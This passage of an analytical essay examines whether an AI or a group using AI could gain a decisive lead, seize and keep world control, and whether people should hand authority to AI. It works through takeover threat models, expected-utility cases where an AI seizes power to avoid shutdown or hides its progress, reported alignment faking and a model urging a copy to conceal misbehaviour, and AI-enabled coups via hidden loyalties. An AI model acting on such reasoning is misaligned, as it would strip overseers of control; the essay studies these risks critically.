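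Ideas also spread when employees change jobs, which Bostrom considers an important channel. But leaks may not speed up as much as research does. Suppose a secret takes a year to reach a rival. In that time, the leader improves 2.5-fold if its capability doubles every nine months, and 4,096-fold if it doubles every month. Kokotajlo notes that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb. The slowness of leaks is probably the best remaining part of the case for slow-takeoff dominance. However, AI could also make spying faster, and a thief who copied the latest weights would gain a year's progress in one night.

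### The race in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no company has an obvious overall lead. The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem and broke into the UK's hardest simulated network. Anthropic's Claude chose experiments more efficiently than human experts and, in November, helped a mathematician at the company prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. These were different tasks, so we can't use them to work out how many months separate the companies. But a company with a 64-fold advantage would presumably be ahead on nearly every task.

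The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the leading models. If the gap is six months, the leaders are 1.6 times as capable if capability doubles every nine months, and about 3.2 times as capable if it doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizon does. Neither figure looks like a decisive advantage over a large country.

Public models may be a poor guide to the size of a lead, however. Axios reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in tests. It also reported that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be safely released, and that some are discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. If this is right, open-weight models are further behind the frontier than public comparisons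 suggest. It doesn't show that either company is ahead of the other, because both reportedly have such models. But if the companies stopped releasing their best models, outsiders would find it much harder to notice that one of them had taken a large lead.

Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. During a six-week delay, rivals who carry on would improve by about 11% if capability doubles every nine months, but 2.6-fold if it doubled every month. A voluntary pause therefore gives up more of a lead when progress is faster, which may be when pauses are most needed.

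### Turning a lead into power

A better AI doesn't control anything until it or someone else uses its abilities to gain money, weapons or influence. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a practical test, under which an actor has a decisive advantage if it can single-handedly stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and might plausibly be willing to do so. The actor wouldn't need to run the world's schools or hospitals, because its lead would keep growing once the others had stopped.

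*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a decisive advantage may require a very large lead. Suppose we divide AI progress into numbered levels. A country with AI at level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. The leader would then have to stay many levels ahead, not just reach a high level first. People who want to win the race often assume instead that some level would let its owner defeat anyone one level below.

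Economic growth is the slowest way to turn a lead into power. If a company produces 0.1% of the world's output and doubles in size every year while everyone else grows by 3%, it needs a little over ten years to match the rest of the world. Doubling every month would cut this to ten months, but factories, mines and power stations can't expand that fast. A reader of Grace's post objected that a project wouldn't need half of the world economy if it controlled enough armed forces. Christiano answered that a company that dominated the economy was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to succeed in stealing everyone else's.

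Military technology could make a lead decisive more quickly, because a small number of superior weapons can sometimes defeat many older ones. Kokotajlo's example is the wooden warship, which iron-hulled steamships made obsolete within about a decade. But an AI that designed a better weapon in a day would still need people or robots to build it, test it and train with it. *Against racing to AGI* cites research on earlier general-purpose technologies which suggests that AI progress is unlikely to lead quickly to military dominance. On that view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons such as drones, and slow progress in robotics would limit how fast anyone could make them. If production took two years and the rival was six months behind, the rival would probably have the same design long before the weapons were ready.

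*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* adds that the first dangerous technologies from a very advanced AI will probably be ones that experts already expect within 20 to 50 years, since those are easier to reach. For example, H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, about 30 years before anyone built one. If this pattern holds, governments can start preparing some defences before they know who will lead.

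Cyberattacks involve the least physical delay. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed less than a day to break into the UK test network, and a leader could run thousands of such attacks at once. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite research suggesting that small investments favour the attacker, while large ones may favour the defender. Suppose a network has 100 flaws. If the attacker and the defender each find a random half of them, the attacker is almost certain to know one that the defender has missed. If each has a 99.9% chance of finding any given flaw, the chance that the attacker knows one the defender has missed falls to about 10%. Better AI on both sides would therefore help defenders most when their search was nearly complete. A leader whose AI finds flaws that its rivals' AI can't find would keep the advantage.

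Breaking into a country's computers also doesn't by itself give an attacker control of the country. Engineers can disconnect machines and restore them from backups, and soldiers can carry on without some of their networks. Secret access to a rival's systems is useless as a threat, because the rival, once warned, will look for the access and close it. An attacker would therefore have to use the access without warning and gain something lasting before the victims recovered.

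### Nuclear weapons and sabotage

Nuclear weapons could still deter whoever holds the lead. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, this requires that the victim's leaders be able and willing to retaliate, that enough of their weapons survive the first attack, and that the damage matter to the attacker. A lead is decisive only if it removes at least one of these conditions.

Disabling nearly all the weapons may not be enough. Suppose a country has 200 warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. On average two get through, and the chance that none gets through is only 13%. Even at 99.9% per warhead, the chance that at least one gets through is 18%. The attacker also can't rehearse against the real opponent, so it would have to trust an estimate it had never fully tested.

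AI could still weaken deterrence, for example by helping to find missiles and submarines. *Against racing to AGI* warns that the mere belief that a rival can do this is dangerous, because a government that fears losing its weapons has a reason to fire them at the first ambiguous warning. A supposed decisive advantage could then lead to a nuclear war that nobody wins.

The closest historical test is the early Cold War, when only the United States had atomic bombs and a practical way to deliver them. Several senior officers and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured a preventive war, according to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Eisenhower balked at the likely number of deaths. It isn't clear that the advantage was decisive. As another of Grace's readers pointed out, the Soviet Union had recently recovered from losing huge amounts of territory, much of its army and most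 of its industry. The episode at least shows that a country can be far ahead in the most powerful weapon of its time and let rivals catch up.

Astral Codex Ten argues that a country that is behind, if it expects to be helpless once its rival finishes, must either give in or try something desperate before then. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a theory of deterrence on this. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that seems about to gain dominance through AI, by methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Each power would know this and hold back. They think this situation, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, already exists, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

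The threat could be credible even if sabotage risked nuclear war. Suppose a government considers permanent subjection half as bad as a nuclear war, and thinks sabotage would work but carries a 10% risk of causing such a war. It would then do better to sabotage the leader if it put the leader's chance of achieving dominance above 20%. Delaying the project by six months would erase a six-month lead, so the sabotage wouldn't have to destroy the project for good.

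But rivals have to notice the bid in time. A missile launch is visible within minutes, while an AI project can improve its software with no visible change outside its data centres. If dominance requires being many levels ahead, rivals may also have no single event to respond to. They might strike at an ordinary training run, or wait for clearer evidence until it was too late. A large lead would also make sabotage harder, because the leader could use its AI to protect its networks and spread copies of its models over many sites. So sabotage works best early, when the danger is least certain and a government would find sabotage hardest to justify.

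Deterrence also weakens over time in Gan's model of an agreement between two countries to pause AI development. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so the longer it has lasted, the faster a country that secretly restarts can advance. The follower initially needs 12 months to catch up with the halted leader, but after two years it needs only 5.7. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth the cost of monitoring after about 19 months, or almost 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Those two limits depend on invented payoffs, but chip accumulation would also weaken a threat of sabotage, since each month of production leaves less time to detect a breakout and respond.

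The most serious criticism is that the policy could cause the war it is meant to prevent. A government whose data centres have been bombed may retaliate, and *Against racing to AGI* counts preventive war among the main catastrophic risks of an AI race. For premise 5, the threat of such attacks makes a decisive lead harder to get, but it also gives the leader a reason to hide its progress and finish quickly.

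### One company stopping the others

People in the industry discuss a decisive lead as a real possibility. In October 2026, The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told his staff about three proposals for developing AI safely. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) gives more detail on that report. One proposal was an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Another was to merge the leading laboratories or channel their research through a single international consortium.

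In the third, one company would be the first to build AI that can improve itself, gain overwhelming economic power from it, and use that power to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. Altman named this the Eliezer plan, after Yudkowsky, who had coined the term "pivotal act" for using an aligned AI to halt all competing projects. Altman rejected the plan, saying "Obviously I think that one's terrible", but he also told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors.

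Altman's remarks are evidence of what the head of a leading company takes seriously, but they don't show whether the plan would work. In his description, the company gains power through the economy, the slowest of the three ways to exploit a lead. Meanwhile, its data centres would be in the territory of a government that could seize them.

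## Whether a dominant AI would take control and keep it

Premise 6 is that an AI able to take over the world would do so and then stay in charge. Nobody can test this directly, but Bostrom discusses a loose precedent, the US monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, which did not lead to American rule of the world.

While only the United States had nuclear weapons, its leaders could have threatened the Soviet Union with nuclear attack unless it stopped trying to build a bomb. Bertrand Russell, a philosopher who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, at times supported preventive war, according to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*. American leaders could also have traded their monopoly for a strong world authority. They tried a version of this in 1946 with the Baruch plan, which would have put nuclear technology under a United Nations agency and removed the great powers' right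 to veto penalties for cheating. Stalin refused because the West could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union and its allies.

The American case is weak evidence about a dominant AI, because the American lead may never have been decisive. Grace thinks the United States could plausibly have dominated the world, but that any small group of Americans would have found this hard. An AI might not need a whole nation's cooperation to do so.

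### Why an AI might not hold back

Bostrom gives several reasons why a human organisation might not use a decisive advantage, and doubts that they would restrain an AI as much.

People usually get less out of each extra unit of wealth or territory. Bostrom notes that few would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and that a state would not risk all its territory for a 10% chance of a tenfold expansion. These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because both bets only break even on average. Even an agent that valued every acre equally would have no reason to accept them. A better test is whether people accept risky bets that are clearly favourable on average, and they decline many of those too.

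Conspirators also have to worry about one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power from the other 40, then 35 of the 60 might later do the same to the remaining 25. Everyone therefore has some reason to uphold the existing rules. A single unified AI would not have this problem, though thousands of copies might.

Leaders can't be sure that seizing power would get them what they want, since even successful revolutions often disappoint the people who start them. A superintelligence might predict the results better and win with less harm. A nuclear attack in the late 1940s would have killed huge numbers of people, but a sufficiently advanced AI might disarm everyone without hurting anybody, or persuade them to disarm.

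### A gamble for the world

Suppose an agent controls 10% of the world's resources and can try to take the rest. It has a 60% chance of getting everything and a 40% chance of ending up with 0.1%. If its utility is linear, meaning that it values every extra unit equally, the gamble is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.001, or about 0.60. Keeping what it has is worth 0.10, so it accepts. If its utility is logarithmic, so that every doubling is worth the same, the gamble is worth

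0.6 × ln 1 + 0.4 × ln 0.001 ≈ −2.76

and keeping 10% is worth ln 0.1, or about −2.30, so it declines. The table adds an agent that needs only 5% of the world for its purposes and has no use for more.

| Agent's utility | Keeping 10% | Gambling | Chance of success it would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.10 | 0.60 | about 10% |
| Logarithmic | −2.30 | −2.76 | about 67% |
| Satisfied with 5% | 1 | 0.61 | 100% |

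An AI with a decisive advantage would very likely succeed in taking control, so logarithmic utility would not deter it from trying. Diminishing returns mainly deter an AI that is unsure of its lead.

The table also assumes that the agent can safely keep its 10%. Suppose instead that people might shut it down and leave it with 0.1%. The logarithmic agent prefers the 60% gamble if it puts the risk of shutdown above 10%. The easily satisfied agent prefers it if it puts the risk above 40%. If its chance of winning were 95% instead of 60%, a risk above 5% would be enough. An AI that wanted very little could therefore take over the world to protect itself.

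### What trained systems might want

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that a misaligned AI today would have good reason to expect to be shut down. Under present law, an AI owns nothing, and the company that owns it may delete or retrain it. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80%. If the AI resisted, the government would almost certainly take the company's side.

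That argument assumes the AI has goals of its own. None of the three utility functions describes today's systems well, because developers reward them for results such as working code, not for owning things. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, gives the usual reasons for expecting trouble anyway. Developers can shape an AI's goals only indirectly, by training it with rewards that may not match what they want. When circumstances change, an AI that behaved well in training may turn out to have learned a different goal. Whatever the goal is, more power and resources would usually help the AI achieve it.

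Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which AI models used deceit to protect their goals. Anthropic, for example, deliberately produced a misaligned version of Claude, which reasoned that it should "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed its evaluations. In other tests, models schemed when this served an objective in their instructions. Meta's CICERO, which plays the strategy game Diplomacy better than the average human player, made alliances with people and then broke them. People supplied the goal in all these cases, so the experiments are better evidence that an AI can scheme than that ordinary training will give it goals that lead it to scheme. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempt to get another copy of itself to hide its misbehaviour is a less artificial example, but a desire to escape blame is very different from a desire to govern.

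On the other side, Wu argues that an AI with several objectives would have to balance many considerations, and that the best balance might not involve controlling the world. Bostrom himself observes that people often act out a social role instead of maximizing anything. He thinks an AI need not do so. But language models learn from human writing, and companies train them to play a particular character, so they may be more like people in this respect than the agents he had in mind would be. Developers can't test whether a model would stay in character by giving it a real chance to take over the world, so they will have to judge from its behaviour while people can still correct it.

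In a 2023 survey that Salib and Goldstein cite, thousands of AI researchers gave a chance of about 19% that people will lose control of advanced AI, resulting in extinction or something similarly bad. This is only opinion, but the estimate already allows for the possibility that AI never becomes powerful enough for this to happen. Researchers who give 19% overall should therefore give a higher figure if they assume that AI does become that powerful.

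### Bargaining instead of fighting

Even an AI that wanted more might prefer a deal to a war. In Salib and Goldstein's model, people and AI each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. Each side gets 3,000 points if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

Salib and Goldstein propose to change these incentives by giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue. People and AIs could then make billions of small trades, such as computing power for a cancer cure, and a war would destroy the gains from all future trade. If those gains were large enough, neither side would want to attack a peaceful partner, though each would still want to attack if it expected the other to. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*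 (2026) similarly concludes that peace with an AGI, meaning an AI with broadly human abilities, is possible if the AI expects to gain less from confrontation than from compliance. Otherwise, conflict is the only stable result.

War is also wasteful. If it would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would win half the time, each can expect 40% from fighting. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more than 40%. More generally, suppose the AI would win with probability p and a war would destroy a share c of everything. Both sides prefer a deal if it leaves people with a share between

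(1 − p)(1 − c) and 1 − p(1 − c)

If the AI has a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1% of what is at stake, a deal to avoid the war would leave people with between 1% and 2%. The AI could still rule the world under such a deal.

As the AI's chance of winning a conflict (p) approaches 1 and the losses from fighting (c) approach 0, the two sides have nothing left to bargain over. Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation is impossible with an AI of unlimited power, and Goldstein says that bargaining models don't apply to humans who step on anthills. But they think this limit is a long way off, because the AI would have to win so quickly and cleanly that the losing side had no time to destroy resources out of spite. Even an AI that was better than people at everything could gain by leaving its less valuable work to them, just as a surgeon who types fast may still employ a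 typist. That reason for keeping people would disappear if they used up energy or some other scarce input that the AI could put to better use.

Premise 5 assumes an overwhelming advantage, so the bargaining argument applies better to an AI that is still gaining power. But such an AI would have trouble making believable promises. Suppose people have a 70% chance of winning a war today but would have only a 10% chance next year, and a war would destroy 20% of all resources. Fighting now would give them 56% of all resources on average. If they waited, the AI could push them down to 8% next year, whatever it had promised. They would do better to attack now, unless a year of peace made the economy more than seven times bigger. The AI would also have a reason to hide how fast it was improving.

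Goldstein considers such power shifts one of the main causes of a possible war between people and AI. He also expects the two sides to disagree about who would win, because AI's abilities are hard to measure. Such a war might be hard to limit, since an AI may have no cities or civilians it wants spared. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) agrees that cooperation can be more beneficial than dominance, but concludes that people could no longer enforce cooperation once AI surpassed them.

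### People who rule through AI

An AI might also seize power on somebody's orders. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. AI systems loyal to a single person could replace them, which would remove much of the problem of factions that Bostrom describes.

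The head of an AI project could also hide such loyalties in the project's own systems. Those systems would help design the next generation and pass the loyalty on, until armed forces around the country were using AI that secretly served the project's leader. Or the leader could keep the strongest models for private use and have them plan the coup, design weapons and break into military networks. Controlling part of the armed forces might be enough, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other units from intervening.

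This scenario relies on much of premises 1 to 5, as does the one in which an AI rules. Both need AI that is better than experts at strategy and other skills useful for seizing power, and both become more likely if self-improvement gives one project a large lead. A coup in one country needs a smaller lead, since the coup's leader only has to overcome that country's institutions. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that anyone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the leading AI country.

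The two scenarios differ on premise 6. An AI that rules in its own right must have ambitions that people failed to prevent or remove, while a human ruler already has the ambition and needs the AI to obey. Better methods for making AI obedient would therefore make an AI ruler less likely, but they could also help a dictator. Some precautions, such as audits for hidden loyalties or goals, work against both.

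It could be hard to tell whether a human or an AI had taken control. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader suggests that misaligned AIs might keep a human leader in place while this was convenient. Another contributor notes that a coup leader could do little to prevent this, because most people would oppose the coup and the leader couldn't use them to check the AIs. If the leader could no longer replace the AIs, the AIs would be in control, even if the leader didn't know it.

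### How such rule could last

Amadori and colleagues doubt that a country that won the AI race could be sure of its own internal stability. But an AI ruler, or a regime that relied on AI, would have unusual ways of staying in power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a set of goals exactly, and that institutions run by AI could then pursue those goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

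The argument that a dominant AI would keep control relies partly on its ability to copy its goals. Suppose the AI keeps several copies, each with an independent 1% chance of damage every year, and restores them annually to the version that most copies share. Damage would affect most of the copies in the same year about once every 3,400 years if there were three copies, and about once every two billion years if there were eleven.

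An AI also doesn't age, so it would avoid the succession struggles that often follow a dictator's death. If one machine failed, a saved copy could take over. A human who ruled through AI would still die, and might have to leave an AI in charge of the regime's policies to make them permanent, which would turn human rule into AI rule.

The ruler would also have to stop new rivals from appearing. AI could monitor nearly all communications and movements at once, and every copy could be equally loyal, whereas secret police can't listen to every conversation and some officers may sympathize with the people they watch. Readers of Grace's post disagreed about how complete this control would have to be. One argued that a rival AI could hide for tens of thousands of years, or leave Earth at nearly the speed of light. Another replied that the ruler could tolerate other AIs if it limited their power,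 for instance by rationing their computing.

### What could end it

For a regime to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, its risk of collapse from all causes must average no more than about one in ten million per year. Keeping extra copies of its goals protects only against accidents that affect the copies separately. If there is a one-in-10,000 chance each year of a mistake that reaches all the copies, such as a faulty update, the goals will survive for about 10,000 years on average, however many copies there are.

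The ruler might also change as it learned. Two copies with the same instruction to protect human welfare could reach different conclusions about a technology newer than the instruction. Restoring both from the original would end the disagreement, but it would also erase what they had learned. Distance would make such disagreements harder to manage. A copy near the closest star would wait more than eight years for an answer from Earth, so it would need to make many decisions alone.

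Redesigning the AI is riskier than copying it. If each redesign has a 99% chance of preserving the AI's goals, they have about a 50% chance of surviving 69 redesigns. Salib argues that an AI with goals of its own has a reason not to improve itself quickly, because a more capable successor might not share them. An AI without rivals could stop redesigning itself, but it would then have to handle new problems without improving its abilities.

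Backups of the AI on several continents would survive most natural disasters. They might not survive a very large asteroid impact or an attack by a more advanced alien civilization.

An AI ruler's biggest weakness in its early years might be that it still needed people. Wu notes that AI depends on human maintenance and uses a lot of energy. He estimates that AlphaGo used about 164,000 watts to play Go in 2016, compared with about 20 for its human opponent. If an AI took power before robots could run power stations and make chips, the people doing that work could go on strike. *AI-enabled coups* warns that AI workers could eventually make strikes useless. An AI would therefore have a reason to wait before taking control openly, but waiting would also give people time to discover its plans and rivals time to catch up.

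## Whether people would or should hand over authority

If people chose to give an AI authority, the AI wouldn't need a decisive lead over its rivals or any wish to seize power. People might make that choice because they thought it would be wrong not to.

### The argument from better judgment

The usual case for a handover has three premises:

1. In decisions of a certain kind, AI has shown better judgment than people.
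2. Worse decisions of that kind cost lives.
3. Keeping a decision in human hands is not worth avoidable deaths.

If all three are true, it is irrational or even wrong for people to keep making those decisions. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) attributes roughly this reasoning to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others, although Amodei denies wanting AI to rule.

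Supporters use the self-driving car as their model case. Suppose human drivers kill 40,000 people a year in some country and automated cars would kill 8,000. Each year of delay then means 32,000 more deaths, and the pleasure of driving seems a poor reason to accept them.

The car is a good case partly because the evidence would be clear. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, an automated fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is safer. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover that distance in 300 days.

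Governments make their biggest decisions far less often. Suppose they get one in ten decisions about war and peace badly wrong. An AI would have to get 29 right in a row to reach the same confidence, which would take 145 years if such a decision came up every five years. Trying the AI in 29 countries at once would be quicker, but those countries would have to hand over the decision before anyone had the evidence. AI now roughly matches the best human forecasters on short-term questions, but this falls far short of showing that it has better judgment about war.

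### From driving to governing

Nearly everyone agrees that a self-driving car should reach its destination without hurting anyone, and even then the passenger chooses the destination. In politics, people disagree about which goals to pursue.

Suppose an AI correctly predicts that closing schools for a term during an epidemic would save 2,000 lives and make a million children miss a term of education. Closing them is better only if one death is worse than 500 missed terms, and two voters who accept the forecast can still disagree about whether it is. AI has so far shown skill at estimating the probabilities in an expected-value calculation, but somebody still has to decide how much each outcome is worth.

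Mills lists protecting people from harming themselves among the things that AI might one day do better than any person. An AI might well know how to stop people from smoking or climbing dangerous mountains, but a record of successful predictions can't establish whether anyone should stop them.

The argument does apply to some government work. Few people object in principle to spotting epidemics early or predicting floods, and if an AI did these jobs much better than people do, refusing to use it would be hard to defend. Some political disagreements are also about facts. A voter who opposes a tax because they mistakenly believe it will destroy jobs might support it after seeing an accurate forecast.

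A parliament could also settle the values by vote and leave the rest to the AI. It might decide that one death counts as much as 1,000 lost school terms. But a government makes thousands of such trade-offs, and legislators often discover what they care about only when they see a particular plan. The more of these trade-offs the AI decides for them, the closer it comes to governing.

### Knowing best and being in charge

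Knowing best about goals as well as means would not give an AI a right to rule, according to an argument by the philosopher David Estlund. In a 2006 debate with the economist Bryan Caplan over whether economists should have extra political power, such as more votes or the right to review laws, Estlund objected that "I'm right about what the law should be" does not imply "I should rule" (Cato Unbound, 2006). He calls inferring the second from the first the expert/boss fallacy. We seem to accept his point in everyday life, where a nutritionist may know better than you what you should eat but has no authority to decide it for you.

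According to Bleeding Heart Libertarians, a political philosophy blog, Estlund divides the case for rule by the knowledgeable into three claims: that some political questions have correct answers, that some citizens know more of those answers than others, and that greater knowledge justifies greater power. He accepts the first two but rejects the third.

Estlund thinks expertise can justify authority only if the claim to expertise is acceptable to all reasonable citizens. This condition would be hard for an AI to meet, because a reasonable citizen could distrust a system that nobody fully understands and that a company built for profit, even if the system was right about everything.

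In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan replied that "because I know best", if true, is a more satisfactory reason than "because there are more of us", and that majorities boss people around, much as a panel of economists would. Estlund agreed in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), and said that bosses can be legitimate, but that knowing best isn't enough to make them so. Democracy may also have trouble passing his test of general acceptability, since some apparently reasonable people reject majority rule.

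The philosopher Jason Brennan appeals more directly to results. Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* presents his reply to Estlund that incompetence can disqualify people from power even if expertise doesn't entitle anyone to it. A defendant can object to a jury that ignored the evidence without claiming that the cleverest person should decide the case. Voters and ministers also impose their decisions on others, who may be entitled to expect competence.

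If a government's mistakes killed a million people whom an AI would have saved, that is a powerful complaint against the government. But a government can be worse than an AI and still be competent, just as a surgeon whose patients survive 95% of the time is still fit to operate when a colleague reaches 97%. Brennan's reply also supports removing bad decision-makers, or making them consult the AI, more directly than it supports putting the AI in charge.

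Even if only results matter, obeying an expert helps people only if they can recognise the expert more reliably than they can judge the question themselves. Citizens who have different values and have used different AIs may have good reasons to trust different ones, in which case no single AI has a claim to everyone's obedience.

Citizens could instead vote to give an AI power. Its authority would then come from the vote, and Estlund's objection would be much weaker. However, if the vote is irrevocable, it also binds those who voted against it and everyone born afterwards.

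### Acting on what people would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed another way to deal with disputed goals. The AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more, rather than on its makers' values or people's present opinions.

The idea relies on a distinction between a decision and a volition. In an example from LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He chooses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

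LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes an AI that would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI would do this for all of humanity, and the desires on which these idealized people converged would shape its goals. Yudkowsky did not want the AI to act on idealized wishes that conflicted.

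In the epidemic example, suppose 60% of people now want the schools open, but 95% would want them closed if they understood the disease and had thought about it for years. The AI would then have a reason to close them. If the better-informed population were evenly split instead, the AI would not intervene. A sovereign AI of this kind might therefore do very little.

The proposal is attractive partly because it leaves room for moral progress. If someone in 1700 had built an AI to enforce prevailing opinion forever, it might have preserved slavery. An AI that followed what those people would have wanted after learning and thinking more might have helped to abolish it.

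A person may not have a single extrapolated volition. What people come to believe can depend on what they read first and whom they argue with, and a priest and a physicist might disagree about which education would make someone wiser. The AI would have to choose, and its makers' values could still influence that choice.

Despain Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, denies that anyone has a coherent volition to hand over. On this view, people and societies are both coalitions of conflicting wills, and any permanent settlement of those conflicts would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it.

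A group can also lack a coherent preference even if each of its members has one. Suppose three people rank three constitutions:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Chloe | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever constitution the AI picks, a majority would prefer another. More knowledge removes the cycle only if it changes somebody's ranking. Yudkowsky's requirement of convergence would stop the AI from imposing any of the three constitutions, but a ruler has to settle questions like this one.

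Even where everyone's idealized wishes agree, nobody has actually consented. The simplest way to help Fred is to tell him where the diamond is and let him choose again. An AI could help humanity in the same way while people could follow its explanations. But the proposal matters most when people can't follow them, and then they also can't check whether the AI has predicted their wishes correctly or is using those wishes as an excuse. Nobody can ever score forecasts of what people would want after centuries of reflection.

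### The dispute of autumn 2026

People in the AI industry began to argue publicly about a handover in October and November 2026. *The Silent Consensus* (2026) adapts a lecture that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave at Harvard. Ball stated that the views were his own. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball said the industry has largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of governments and companies. In his account, people agree that this is inevitable, not that it is good.

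Ball says he despises this consensus. He argues that anyone who held it five or ten years ago, if told what AI can do today, would have predicted much higher unemployment than there is. That is some evidence that people keep their roles longer than one would expect from AI's abilities alone, though it is weaker evidence about systems that need no supervision. Ball concedes that if companies run entirely by AI began to outperform human-run ones, we might have to abandon many basic principles of liberalism.

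Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes encountering similar views after moving to San Francisco. Someone building AI at a large company told her he saw no other option for humanity once superintelligence existed. It wasn't his preferred outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would consent to it.

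Teslo also quotes a recent essay in which Scott Alexander says that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and humanity. She asks how anyone could establish that it was aligned. People who doubt that anyone could meet Alexander's condition can accept his conclusion and still oppose every handover that might actually happen.

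On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Three days later, Mills reported in Axios that, according to people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited an old company slide about a "utopia ruled by god in a box" and a remark by Amodei in February that society would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI. Mills noted that Amodei had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic responded that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

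Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wrote that people should never trade away legitimacy or self-determination for more efficiency or security. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he said would not be justified even by more efficient decisions. This is close to Estlund's view. Amodei also said the Axios article confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its reporting.

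The distinction between delegating tasks and handing over authority explains how Amodei could favour AI in life-critical cases and still reject AI rule, but it is harder to apply to a ministry than to a car. An AI might forecast tax revenue, draft the budget, check it for errors and write the minister's answers to parliament. Each of these is a task, but a minister who can no longer judge any of the results has little real authority left.

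Sam Altman also rejected a gradual handover, calling it a "terrible idea". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), he said earlier in November that offering to cure cancer in exchange for all human agency would be a terrible sales pitch. So the heads of the rival companies officially agree that people should stay in control. Amodei complained that some of them repeat slogans about human control without building anything different. The companies compete for customers and public trust, which is a reason to treat all their statements with some caution.

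In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, despite his denial, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements and doubted that the 2023 slide had gone through full corporate approval. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects instead that nobody ever voted for companies to build machines that would replace people.

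Nobody appears to have published a proper survey of support for a handover, so it is hard to say how common that support is. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, with more support inside the AI companies. Ball told Axios that the view is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but added that only some of the people who hold it think it is good. Both estimates come from people who oppose a handover. A useful survey would have to ask separately whether people expect a handover and whether they want one.

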